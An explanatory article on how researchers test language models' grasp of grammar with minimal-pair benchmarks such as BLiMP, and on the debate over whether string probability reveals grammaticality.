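# What benchmark scores show about the linguistic knowledge of language models

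## What does it mean to say that a language model knows grammar?

A language model is a computer system that learns, from a large body of text, to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and nearly everything they write is grammatical. Linguists and computer scientists test how much of a language these models have learned using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a fixed scoring method. Models score well on many benchmarks of grammar and meaning. Researchers disagree about what these scores show, partly because "knowing grammar" can mean several different things, and partly because many of the scores are based on probabilities, which linguists have treated as separate from grammar since the 1950s.

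Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the study of language through prediction to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1951 experimented with guessing the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. For some decades afterwards, most researchers, influenced by the linguist Noam Chomsky, preferred to write grammatical rules into their programs by hand. Those programs took a lot of work to build and failed easily on ordinary, varied language. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017, and their developers write no grammatical rules into them.

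### How a model assigns a probability to a sentence

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable in the future. A model trained only this way is called a base model. Companies train their chatbots further to follow instructions and hold conversations, which produces instruction-tuned models.

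The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the text before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "moon" a probability of 0.001 after "The", and "emerges" a probability of 0.002 after "The moon". The probability of "The moon emerges" is then 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.002, or one in ten million. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which they can add instead of multiplying. In base ten, the sum here is −1.3 − 3 − 2.7 = −7. Every string gets a probability above zero, however garbled, and long strings tend to get less than short ones because each further word multiplies the total by a number below one.

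### Grammatical, probable, acceptable

Grammaticality is a different property. Chomsky set out the difference in *Syntactic Structures*, a book of 1957 that Lightfoot (2002) introduced in its second edition. There he treated the grammar of a language as a device that generates all of its grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical strings. A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules, whether or not anybody would ever want to use it. His example was a pair of strings:

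- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense and, as far as Chomsky could tell, neither had ever occurred in English, so neither meaning nor past occurrence can explain the difference between them. Yet English speakers recognise the first as a sentence, read it aloud with normal sentence intonation and remember it easily, whereas they read the second as a list of unrelated words. Chomsky also noted that a speaker may never have heard either "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", and still knows that only "whale" can follow.

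That grammatical does not mean probable is now common ground. Chomsky also held that any statistical model would have to rule out both strings on the same grounds, as equally remote from English, and this is much more doubtful. It is true of a program that only counts which word sequences have occurred. A language model generalises from the sequences in its training text to new ones, so it can assign different probabilities to two strings that are both absent from that text. (The famous pair is no longer much use as a test, since linguists have quoted the first sentence for almost seventy years.)

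Probability and grammaticality still come apart in modern models, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal account of why. They suppose that behind every string there is a message that somebody wants to convey, and that the person either puts the message into words correctly or makes an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over all possible messages m, and over correct (g = 1) and faulty (g = 0) wordings of each:

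P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Under a few further assumptions, chiefly that each message m has one correct wording and that errors are rare, with some small probability ε, this reduces to two approximations. For a grammatical string, log P(s) ≈ log P(m). For an ungrammatical string one error away, log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + a constant. An error thus lowers the log probability by a roughly fixed amount, while the probabilities of messages vary enormously, so an ungrammatical sentence with a common message can easily be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a rare one.

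A language model can assign a higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence than to a grammatical one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom mention several moons. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example in which the difference comes from rare words. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical string is 64 times more probable. No probability cut-off can therefore reliably separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Comparing sentences with the same message works better, because the probability of the message is the same for each and cancels out.

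In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky reserved the word "acceptable" for utterances that are natural and immediately comprehensible. Acceptability comes in degrees, and grammar is only one of the things that affect it. "The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out has left" breaks no rule of English, but it is nearly incomprehensible because the reader has to keep three unfinished subjects in memory at once. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is also grammatical, but it is not very acceptable because it is bizarre. When researchers ask people to rate sentences, they collect judgments of acceptability and have to infer grammaticality from them. Chomsky doubted that anyone would find a test that could directly settle whether a sentence is grammatical.

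### Competence, performance and linguistic theory

The difference between grammatical and acceptable sentences reflects a broader one between competence and performance. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language. Performance is how the speaker uses it in practice, with limited memory, distractions and slips of the tongue. People who know a language still make false starts and change plans mid-sentence. Linguists cannot observe competence directly, so they must infer it from performance. They cannot simply ask speakers either, because according to Chomsky, a grammar should describe what speakers know, and speakers' own reports about their knowledge may be mistaken. Usage-based linguists reject the division and hold that what Chomsky calls competence grows out of use.

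A linguistic theory is an explicit account of what speakers know about their language, how they acquire it, or why languages are as they are. Getting the sentences of one language right is a weak test of such an account, because many grammars will agree on the clear cases. Chomsky therefore asked in 1957 for a theory that would yield a suitable grammar for every language by the same method. His school later tied this to how children learn. Futrell and Mahowald describe the hope that one innate endowment, universal grammar, would explain both how a child can learn a language from limited evidence and why human languages vary only within certain bounds. So a system that produced only perfect English would still not explain most of what linguists want to explain, unless somebody could also say what it had learned and how.

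### Three claims behind one score

Researchers who conclude from a good score that a model knows some rule of grammar may be making any of three different claims. The claim about behaviour is that the model acts as if it followed the rule. The claim about encoding is that something inside the model represents the rule and produces that behaviour. The claim about theory is that the model's success bears on how human language works, or on how people acquire it.

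In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", the main noun of the subject, and not with the closer noun "cabinet". To test a model on this, researchers give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The words before the verb are the same in both cases, so the comparison largely controls for how plausible the content is. A program that used only the last three words could not pass, since "keys" is the fourth word back from the verb.

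A model that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" may simply favour "are" everywhere. Futrell and Mahowald report that, on a set of such sentences, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every case after plural subjects but in only 79 per cent of cases after singular ones, a gap that a general preference for "are" would produce. They therefore also compared the probability of the same verb in two contexts, which removes the effect of any such preference. "Is" was more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one in every case, and "are" was more probable after a plural subject in 95 per cent, so the context does shift the verb's probability in the right direction. But a system that matched the verb to the first noun in the sentence would also get "The keys to the cabinet are" right, and researchers would need a sentence such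 as "The cabinet's keys are on the table" to detect it. To support the claim that a model's behaviour follows the agreement rule, a researcher needs many sentences, in several constructions, chosen so that simpler rules give wrong answers.

Benchmark scores alone cannot establish that a model encodes grammatical information, because two quite different mechanisms can give identical answers. Researchers have to look at the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the subject is singular or plural. Because a probe can detect information the model doesn't use, they can then carry out a causal intervention, in which they change the internal state from plural to singular without changing the words of the sentence. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability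 than "are", it was using the information the probe detected.

Finding a trace of grammatical knowledge in a model is much easier than finding a mechanism, as *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) shows. For each of 25 base models, Li and Kim averaged the internal states over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, and used the difference to classify new sentences. They built this probe from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs (nearly identical sentences, one of which breaks a single rule). It worked on 13.4 per cent of BLiMP's 67 sets in the smallest model and on 94.0 per cent in one of the largest. To check that the probes were not just detecting how probable a sentence was, they built more from improbable grammatical sentences and probable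 ungrammatical ones. No model's average accuracy fell by more than about three percentage points.

This is good evidence that larger models internally distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and that the distinction is not just string probability. It doesn't show that they apply a grammatical rule. A probe of this kind might well detect the error in "The keys to the cabinet is", but it would not show how the model recognized the error or whether it used the fact that "keys" is plural. Li and Kim acknowledge that the mechanism is unknown and that nobody has yet causally tied their signal to representations of sentence structure.

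Even if someone found a working agreement rule inside a model, the claim about theory would still need other support, starting with evidence about what the model had learned from. Language models usually train on far more text than a child hears, and that text contains countless sentences like the one about the keys. In an experiment that Futrell and Mahowald describe, Ahuja and colleagues removed this advantage by training models on English-like text in which the verb always stood directly next to its subject. Such text fits two rules equally well, agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun. When tested on sentences where the two rules conflict, the models made the verb agree with the subject, as people do.

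The data alone cannot explain that choice, so it must come partly from the models' inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. The experiment counts against the view that a learner needs a built-in agreement rule. It does not show whether children have the same bias or learn the rule in the same way.

The further evidence a researcher needs depends on what the language model is supposed to model. Millière distinguishes models of performance, competence and acquisition. A model of performance should make the errors that people make, a model of competence should encode the knowledge that people have, and a model of acquisition should learn that knowledge from roughly the input that children get. Some linguists argue that even this evidence would not help, because a network flexible enough to learn any pattern explains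 nothing about the patterns languages have.

### Crediting too easily, denying too easily

Researchers can credit a language model with grammatical knowledge too easily by accepting a claim on evidence that supports only a weaker one. For example, they might infer from correct answers alone that the model encodes a rule, or infer that it behaves correctly in general from a few sentences that a simpler rule would also get right.

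A wrong answer does not always mean that a model lacks the rule. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself", which is grammatical, and "He went to the store herself", which is not. A model might still assign the second a higher probability, because sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia. The error would then come from how the sentences were paired. People also fail tests of things they know. On the agreement task that GPT-2 took, human participants produced the right verb only 85 per cent of the time, although English speakers know that verbs agree with their subjects. Linguists attribute such errors to performance rather than to missing knowledge. They should consider the same explanation for a model, but it needs independent support in both cases, since otherwise it could excuse any failure.

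Making a test harder to pass without knowing a grammatical rule also tends to make it harder for a model that knows the rule. Futrell and Mahowald suggest putting more words between a subject such as "keys" and its verb, which defeats programs that look back only a few words. The longer sentence can also be harder to process, in which case a wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks the rule.

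## What does a score on a grammar test measure?

Most tests of grammar in language models use minimal pairs. A researcher takes a grammatical sentence, makes a second version that breaks one rule, and compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two. The model gets the pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. What a high score shows about grammar depends on how the researcher built the pairs and on whether comparing probabilities reveals grammaticality.

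### From agreement tests to BLiMP

The early tests covered very little grammar. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues took sentences from English Wikipedia and changed the number of the verb, as in turning "The cat eats mice" into "The cat eat mice". They gave a model the words before the verb and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two verb forms. Using real sentences made the test varied, but the method works for little besides agreement, since few other rules can be broken by changing one ending.

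In 2018, Marvin and Linzen used templates to generate sentence pairs and compared the probabilities of whole sentences. This let them test more rules, including those for reflexive pronouns such as "herself" and for negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative context. For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. Their templates used a vocabulary of fewer than 200 words.

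*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the template method to 12 areas of English grammar and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Linguists wrote 67 templates, and a program filled each one with different words to make 1,000 pairs. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and use nearly the same words, so neither length nor rare words should decide the comparison. The program sometimes generates odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues accepted this because both sentences in such a pair are equally odd, so the grammatical error should explain any difference in probability.

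American English speakers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked a sample of the pairs. Twenty people chose the more acceptable sentence in each of five pairs from every template. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4 per cent of pairs, and individuals did so 88.6 per cent of the time. Researchers usually quote 88.6 per cent as the human baseline. That figure reflects some slips and inattention, so a model that scores 90 per cent does not necessarily know more English grammar than the people tested.

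Researchers can compare the sentences in a pair in three ways. They can compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences, as BLiMP does. They can compare the probabilities of two words after the same beginning ("eats" and "eat" after "The cat"), or of the same word after two different beginnings ("eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats"). The probability of a whole sentence also depends on words that are irrelevant to the grammar being tested. If "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous", a model may assign "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" even though it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The cats".

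Warstadt and colleagues compared the scoring methods on subsets of BLiMP and found broadly similar scores, with some exceptions. Transformer-XL, a 2019 model trained on Wikipedia, did much worse on agreement when the researchers scored whole sentences. The words after the error often reversed the model's preference, which had been correct up to that point.

### Judging one sentence at a time

Linguists also collect judgments of single sentences. CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, contains about 10,000 example sentences from linguistics papers and books, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable. For example, "The book was written by John" is labeled acceptable and "Books were sent to each other by the students" unacceptable. A researcher cannot score a base model on CoLA directly, because there is no generally accepted way to turn the probability a model assigns to a sentence into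 one of these labels.

The usual solution is to train a classifier on some of the labelled sentences and test it on the rest. After this extra training, models such as BERT (2018) matched the labels almost as well as individual people did, and some did better. But the classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, so we can't tell from its score how much the model knew beforehand. Warstadt and colleagues chose minimal pairs largely to avoid this problem.

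Researchers can also test single sentences without a classifier or a cut-off. They pool all the sentences and calculate how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence has a higher probability than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Statisticians call this figure the AUC (area under the curve). It is 0.5 if the probabilities are useless for telling the two kinds of sentence apart and 1 if they separate them perfectly.

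Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) calculated both measures on BLiMP in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 base model from Meta, got 78 per cent of the pairs right, but its AUC was only about 0.60. The gap was widest where the paired score was best, on agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its noun ("Many girls insulted themselves" against "Many girls insulted herself"). There the model got 98 per cent of pairs right with an AUC of 0.69. Both calculations used the same sentences and probabilities, so the whole difference comes from comparing each sentence with its own partner rather than with an arbitrary sentence.

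### How high the scores are

GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent, the highest of the four models that Warstadt and colleagues tested. The table compares GPT-2's results with their human baseline and with the results of two later base models that Wang and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. All figures are percentages of pairs.

| Area of grammar | Acceptable / unacceptable | Individual people | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
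|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself. | 97.5 | 99.6 | 98 | 99 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs. | 92.2 | 93.3 | 91 | 93 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | 90.9 | 89.0 | 82 | 88 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle. | 97.0 | 84.1 | 92 | 96 |
| Ellipsis | Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few. / … one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 85.0 | 86.6 | 86 | 87 |
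| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping. | 83.9 | 80.5 | 79 | 81 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself. | 87.3 | 80.1 | 81 | 78 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Brett knew what / that many waiters find. | 86.9 | 81.3 | 73 | 77 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark. | 90.0 | 78.3 | 72 | 73 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over. | 88.1 | 78.9 | 68 | 72 |
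| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. | 86.6 | 71.3 | 75 | 64 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 84.9 | 70.6 | 70 | 72 |
| All pairs | | 88.6 | 81.5 | 78 | 79 |

All three models do about as well as people on reflexive and determiner–noun agreement, but worse than people on islands and binding. Islands are parts of a sentence from which a speaker cannot move a question word. In the table's example, "which" has moved to the front and left "bikes" behind. Binding rules determine which noun a pronoun can refer to. In "Carlos said that Lori helped himself", "himself" cannot refer to Carlos because Lori is the nearer subject.

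The category scores hide differences within each category. GPT-2's score on subject–verb agreement fell by 22 points when a noun of the other number came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake". The filler-gap scores combine good results with bad ones. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", the word "what" stands for the thing found, so "find" must have no object, and linguists call the missing object a gap. The models that Warstadt and colleagues tested mostly got pairs right when the bad sentence lacked a necessary gap. They mostly failed when the bad sentence had a gap it should not have, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find". A model that had learned how "what" relates to its gap should get both kinds right.

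*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of grammar in Transformer models. Twenty-five of these reported BLiMP results, with an average score of 72 per cent. The median score was above 85 per cent for every kind of agreement and below 75 per cent for binding, islands, argument structure, control and raising, quantifiers and negative polarity items. Graichen and colleagues describe this as a difference between formal grammar and rules that also involve meaning. Ellipsis is an exception, because it involves meaning but several models matched or beat people on it. The researchers suggest that BLiMP includes only a few cases of ellipsis, which may be easy.

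The best model in the review, RoBERTa-large, reached or exceeded the human baseline in 7 of the 11 categories compared. Models that did well in one category also tended to do well in others. When Graichen and colleagues ranked the models in each category, the average correlation between two rankings was about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They take this as a sign of a general syntactic ability. It could also mean that some models estimate probabilities better than others, which would raise their scores in every category.

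The 72 per cent average is a poor guide to what models can do now because it mixes weak and strong models, and the review includes no study published after 31 July 2025. BERT and its variants account for 58 per cent of the results. These models learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas the models behind today's chatbots predict the next word from the text before it. According to a regression in the review, next-word models score about nine points lower on BLiMP than fill-in models with the same amount of training data. But no study in the review tested fill-in models at the scale of the largest next-word models, so nobody knows whether the gap would persist at that scale.

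### Newer models and other languages

BLiMP scores have not risen much since GPT-2, as the table suggests. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that GPT-2 was trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 15 trillion, nearly 2,000 times as many, and writes far better English. Yet both models get about 70 per cent of the island pairs right, and Llama's overall score is slightly lower. Differences of a few points mean little here, because Wang and colleagues averaged the log probability over the tokens in a sentence, while Warstadt and colleagues summed it. Size alone does not seem to help either. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B on several sets of English pairs, including BLiMP, and both scored around 80 per cent.

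BLiMP's pairs may be part of the explanation. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested negative polarity items and similar words in 33 languages. They took sentences that people had written and removed or replaced the word that made the polarity item grammatical. For instance, "Have you sent this to congress yet?" became "You have sent this to congress yet." Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1 per cent of their English pairs right, but only 68 per cent of BLiMP's pairs on negative polarity items. Both studies adjusted for sentence length.

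The two tests therefore give very different results for this model's knowledge of negative polarity items, and neither is obviously the better measure. BLiMP's sentences come from templates and, according to Güven and colleagues, all its pairs in this category involve the word "ever". Their own test, which alters real sentences, has only 212 English pairs. Speakers who checked a sample of these pairs rejected 30 per cent because the altered sentence did not have the intended error, and Güven and colleagues then corrected or discarded the faulty pairs. Because the test uses real sentences, the correct versions may also have been in the model's training text.

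The largest multilingual test is MultiBLiMP, by Jumelet and colleagues. Güven and colleagues describe it as covering 101 languages with more than 128,000 pairs, all about subject–verb agreement. It is easy for models in well-resourced languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites an average of 95.8 per cent across European languages for the Goldfish models. Each of these has only 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. When such small models score this high, the test leaves little room to show that a larger model knows more about agreement. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) reports results for 77 models on a set of Quebec French minimal pairs covering 20 areas of grammar. Larger models scored higher, and models that did well on this set also did well on MultiBLiMP.

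Recent models' scores on polarity items differ mainly outside English. Every multilingual model that Güven and colleagues tested got at least 98 per cent of the English pairs right. On the 1,771 Dutch pairs, scores ranged from 75.7 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 95.8 per cent for Google's Gemma-3-27B, which was also the best model overall.

These are all open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and compute the probability of any sentence. The companies behind the strongest commercial models do not generally provide these probabilities, so researchers have to ask those models which sentence is better. Tang and Qu (2026) did this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on 348 BLiMP pairs. The models chose the same sentence as the majority of human judges in 94 to 95 per cent of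 pairs. A panel of five people agreed with the majority of the other judges in 93.4 per cent. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the sentence a model chooses when asked may not be the one to which it assigns the higher probability.

### Pairs that people judge differently

Some pairs may be faulty. Tang and Qu rechecked the individual judgments that Warstadt and colleagues had collected and found that, in 19 of the 348 pairs, no more than half of the judges had chosen the intended sentence. The judges split evenly, for example, on "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". A model that ranked every pair as most people do would therefore score slightly below 100 per cent. Tang and Qu point out that such a pair need not be wrong, because the judges may speak different dialects or see the difference as one of degree.

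Using a language model to find faulty pairs is faster and cheaper than using human judges, but it can also remove valid pairs that other models are more likely to get wrong. Tang and Qu tested this on BLiMP and the Quebec French pairs. They asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate each sentence from 1 to 5, and flagged every pair in which the supposedly grammatical sentence did not get the higher rating. They then used ten open-weight models to score all the pairs. Among the pairs whose labels people supported, these models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those Gemini had flagged than on the rest. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs made no difference.

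Gemini had therefore tended to reject the good pairs on which other language models fail. Tang and Qu fixed their procedure in advance and repeated the test on Dutch pairs, where the gap was 13.4 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so we can still use a benchmark cleaned this way to compare models. But its scores will make models look closer to human speakers than they are.

### Why comparing two sentences can work

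Hu and colleagues justify comparing two sentences by using a formula that sums over messages and over correct and faulty wordings. To apply the formula to particular pairs, they need a model of errors.

In their error model, a speaker who makes a mistake produces something close to the correct wording of the message, and each further mistake is about as unlikely as the one before. If ε is the small probability of an error and K is the number of different errors that are possible at each step, a string that is d errors away from the correct wording of message m gets a contribution of roughly

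P(m) × (ε / K)^d

With no errors (d = 0), the contribution is the probability of the message. An ungrammatical string is not the correct wording of any message, so its probability comes mostly from messages whose correct wording is one error away. Messages more errors away add little, because each additional error multiplies the contribution by a very small number.

Hu and colleagues define a minimal pair as a grammatical string and an ungrammatical one that is one error away from it and is most plausibly a failed attempt at the same message. The probability of the message cancels out when the two strings' probabilities are compared only if both conditions hold.

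Their worked example uses the eight strings that result from choosing "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message about one particular moon has a probability of one in a million and the message about several moons one in ten billion, and that any particular error has a probability of one in a thousand. The formula then gives these approximate values:

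| String | Source of most of its probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | one moon, no error | 1 in 1 million |
| The moon emerge | one moon, one error | 1 in 1 billion |
| The moons emerge | several moons, no error | 1 in 10 billion |

"The moon emerges" is a thousand times more probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", so a researcher who compares the two gets the right answer. But "The moon emerge" is ten times more probable than the grammatical "The moons emerge", and GPT-2 also gives "The moon emerge" the higher probability of these two.

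The example also shows that changing one word is not enough to make a good minimal pair. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, and a benchmark could easily pair them. But the ungrammatical string is much more likely to be a faulty version of "The moon emerges" than of "The moons emerge", so a model that handled agreement perfectly well could still fail. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no test sentence is one small error away from another sentence with a much more probable message. Anyone who builds a benchmark from templates would have to check this for thousands of pairs.

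### Three predictions and how they fared

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English and two other base models for Chinese.

They first predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message. If grammaticality alone determined probability, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same very low probability. They found a strong correlation in all five sets of pairs they used for this test. They also predicted that the correlation would weaken as the two sentences became less similar in meaning, which they measured with a separate model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. The results generally supported this prediction.

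These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Two sentences that differ in one word share all their other words, so their probabilities would probably be correlated under almost any theory of how language models work. The less similar pairs may well share fewer words, too.

Hu and colleagues next predicted that the larger the difference in a model's log probability between two sentences, the larger the difference in how people rate them. To test this, they used sentences that people had rated one at a time on a seven-point scale. The English sentences came from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Many of the published pairs were far from minimal. One paired a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". So they kept only the pairs with fairly similar wording.

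In both languages, the model's differences correlated with the human ones. This is better evidence than the correlation within pairs, because it connects the size of the drop in probability to how bad people find the error, and the human ratings do not depend on any model. In English, the correlation was weaker for less similar pairs, as Hu and colleagues expected, but they found no clear sign of this in Chinese. They suggest several reasons, including a less reliable measure of similarity for Chinese.

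The last prediction was that if messages vary greatly in probability, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap heavily when the sentences are not in matched pairs. Hu and colleagues tested this on five English collections, including BLiMP and CoLA, using total log probability and four adjusted versions of it. The adjusted versions included the average per token and a score for how much more probable each word is in context than its general frequency would suggest. Both separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the total did, but no score reached an AUC above 0.75.

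### The dispute over a threshold

Evelina Leivada and colleagues see this overlap as a serious problem for the whole method. In 2024 papers to which Hu and colleagues reply, they argue that people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing a better or worse version of it, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from people. If probability showed whether a sentence is grammatical, they say, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They also object that it is unfair to compare people's judgments of single sentences with a model's scores on pairs.

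The reply about the threshold is convincing. Even for a model with perfect knowledge of grammar, no probability threshold could separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings if the model gave every string some probability above zero, as language models do. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to no more than one, so if an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion, fewer than a billion other strings can be more probable. But a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because speakers can always make a sentence longer. All but a finite number of them must therefore be less probable than that ungrammatical string.

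This argument is about extremely long sentences, but the overlap affects short ones too, because messages differ so much in probability. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) updates Chomsky's example with "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" and its reversal, "Angrily dream thoughts sour flavorless". GPT-2 assigns the grammatical string a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and the reversed one about 2⁻⁹³, so it ranks the pair correctly by a factor of eight. A difference in message between two sentences easily outweighs an advantage that small.

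Wang and colleagues take a more ordinary example from Levy and colleagues (2025), which compares "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a sentence about a key too rusty to go into its keyhole. The first sentence is ungrammatical, but its message is an everyday one, and people often make this kind of mistake when a plural noun such as "cabinets" comes just before the verb. The second is grammatical, but it is unusual and twice as long. Wang and colleagues say that the ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more likely. They also quote a figure from Levy and colleagues that GPT-2's probabilities for the two sentences differ by a factor of 146 trillion. As printed, the figure makes the grammatical sentence more likely, which contradicts the point of the example and is presumably a slip. The fair comparison for the ungrammatical sentence is "The key to the cabinets is on the table",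 which has the same message.

Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge sentences one at a time, and a score on minimal pairs cannot show that a model can do the same. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the test-taker. They borrow an example from Andrew Lampinen, who studies how to compare people and models: nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This justifies testing a model through its probabilities, since it was trained to estimate them, but ranking two sentences is still a different ability from recognising an error in one. On BLiMP, at least, the comparison with people is fairer than Leivada and colleagues' objection suggests, because the human judges also chose between two sentences.

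People's judgments of single sentences do not perfectly separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical either, since plausibility and length affect how acceptable a sentence sounds. Leivada and colleagues are therefore partly holding a model's probabilities to a standard that human ratings do not meet. But speakers can often tell that a strange sentence is grammatical, as with Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and a probability alone does not distinguish strangeness from error.

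Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that, because language models almost always write grammatical sentences, one might expect them to give ungrammatical sentences clearly lower probabilities. As a parallel, they cite mathematical results showing that a learner can't identify exactly which language a set of examples comes from, except in very restricted cases, but can learn to produce new valid sentences of that language under much weaker conditions. A system can write well by finding some good sentences, without being able to sort every possible string into good and bad.

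Roni Katzir raises a more fundamental objection. In a 2023 paper arguing that language models are poor theories of human language, he wrote that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to them. A model is trained only to predict text, and the probability it assigns to a sentence can be low because the message is rare or because the sentence contains an error, with no way to tell which from the number alone. Hu and colleagues answer that grammar still affects the probability and that researchers can isolate its effect by holding the message constant. Katzir and his co-authors have accepted that probability can sometimes follow grammaticality closely enough to be informative.

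High scores on minimal pairs are consistent with both positions. A model that represented grammaticality separately from likelihood would get most pairs right, but so would a model that represented only likelihood, because errors are rare in its training text and usually make a sentence less likely. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier applied to a model's internal states separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did. This counts against Katzir's claim, but the evidence comes from inside the models and not from their benchmark scores.

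## How can a model score well without the knowledge being tested?

A model can pass a grammar test without knowing the grammar if it relies on what researchers call a shortcut, a surface pattern in the text that leads to the right answers. For example, a model that assigns "The cat eats mice" a higher probability than "The cat eat mice" may have learned that verbs agree with their subjects, or only that "cat eats" is a more common pair of words than "cat eat".

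Shortcuts matter to researchers who use language models to study how people learn language. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman have argued that we can learn more from a model's successes than from its failures, because a single model that learns a rule from as little language as a child hears shows that such learning is possible. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, reply that this holds only if a model can't pass the test without learning the rule. They therefore measured how much of BLiMP a program with no grammar can pass.

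### Common word sequences

The usual way to test this is with an n-gram model, which counts word sequences in a body of text and predicts each word from the few before it. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four words. Warstadt and colleagues tested one, built from 3.1 billion tokens of text, on BLiMP. It got 61.2 per cent of the pairs right, compared with 81.5 per cent for GPT-2. Guessing would get 50 per cent, so the 5-gram model's advantage over guessing was about a third of GPT-2's.

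The 5-gram model did best on irregular verb forms, scoring 79.5 per cent to GPT-2's 84.1. To prefer "Aaron broke the unicycle" to "Aaron broken the unicycle", a model only needs to have seen "broke the" after a name more often than "broken the". Short sequences explain much less in other areas. On ellipsis, the 5-gram model scored 36.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-2 scored 86.6. GPT-2 must have used something other than short sequences there.

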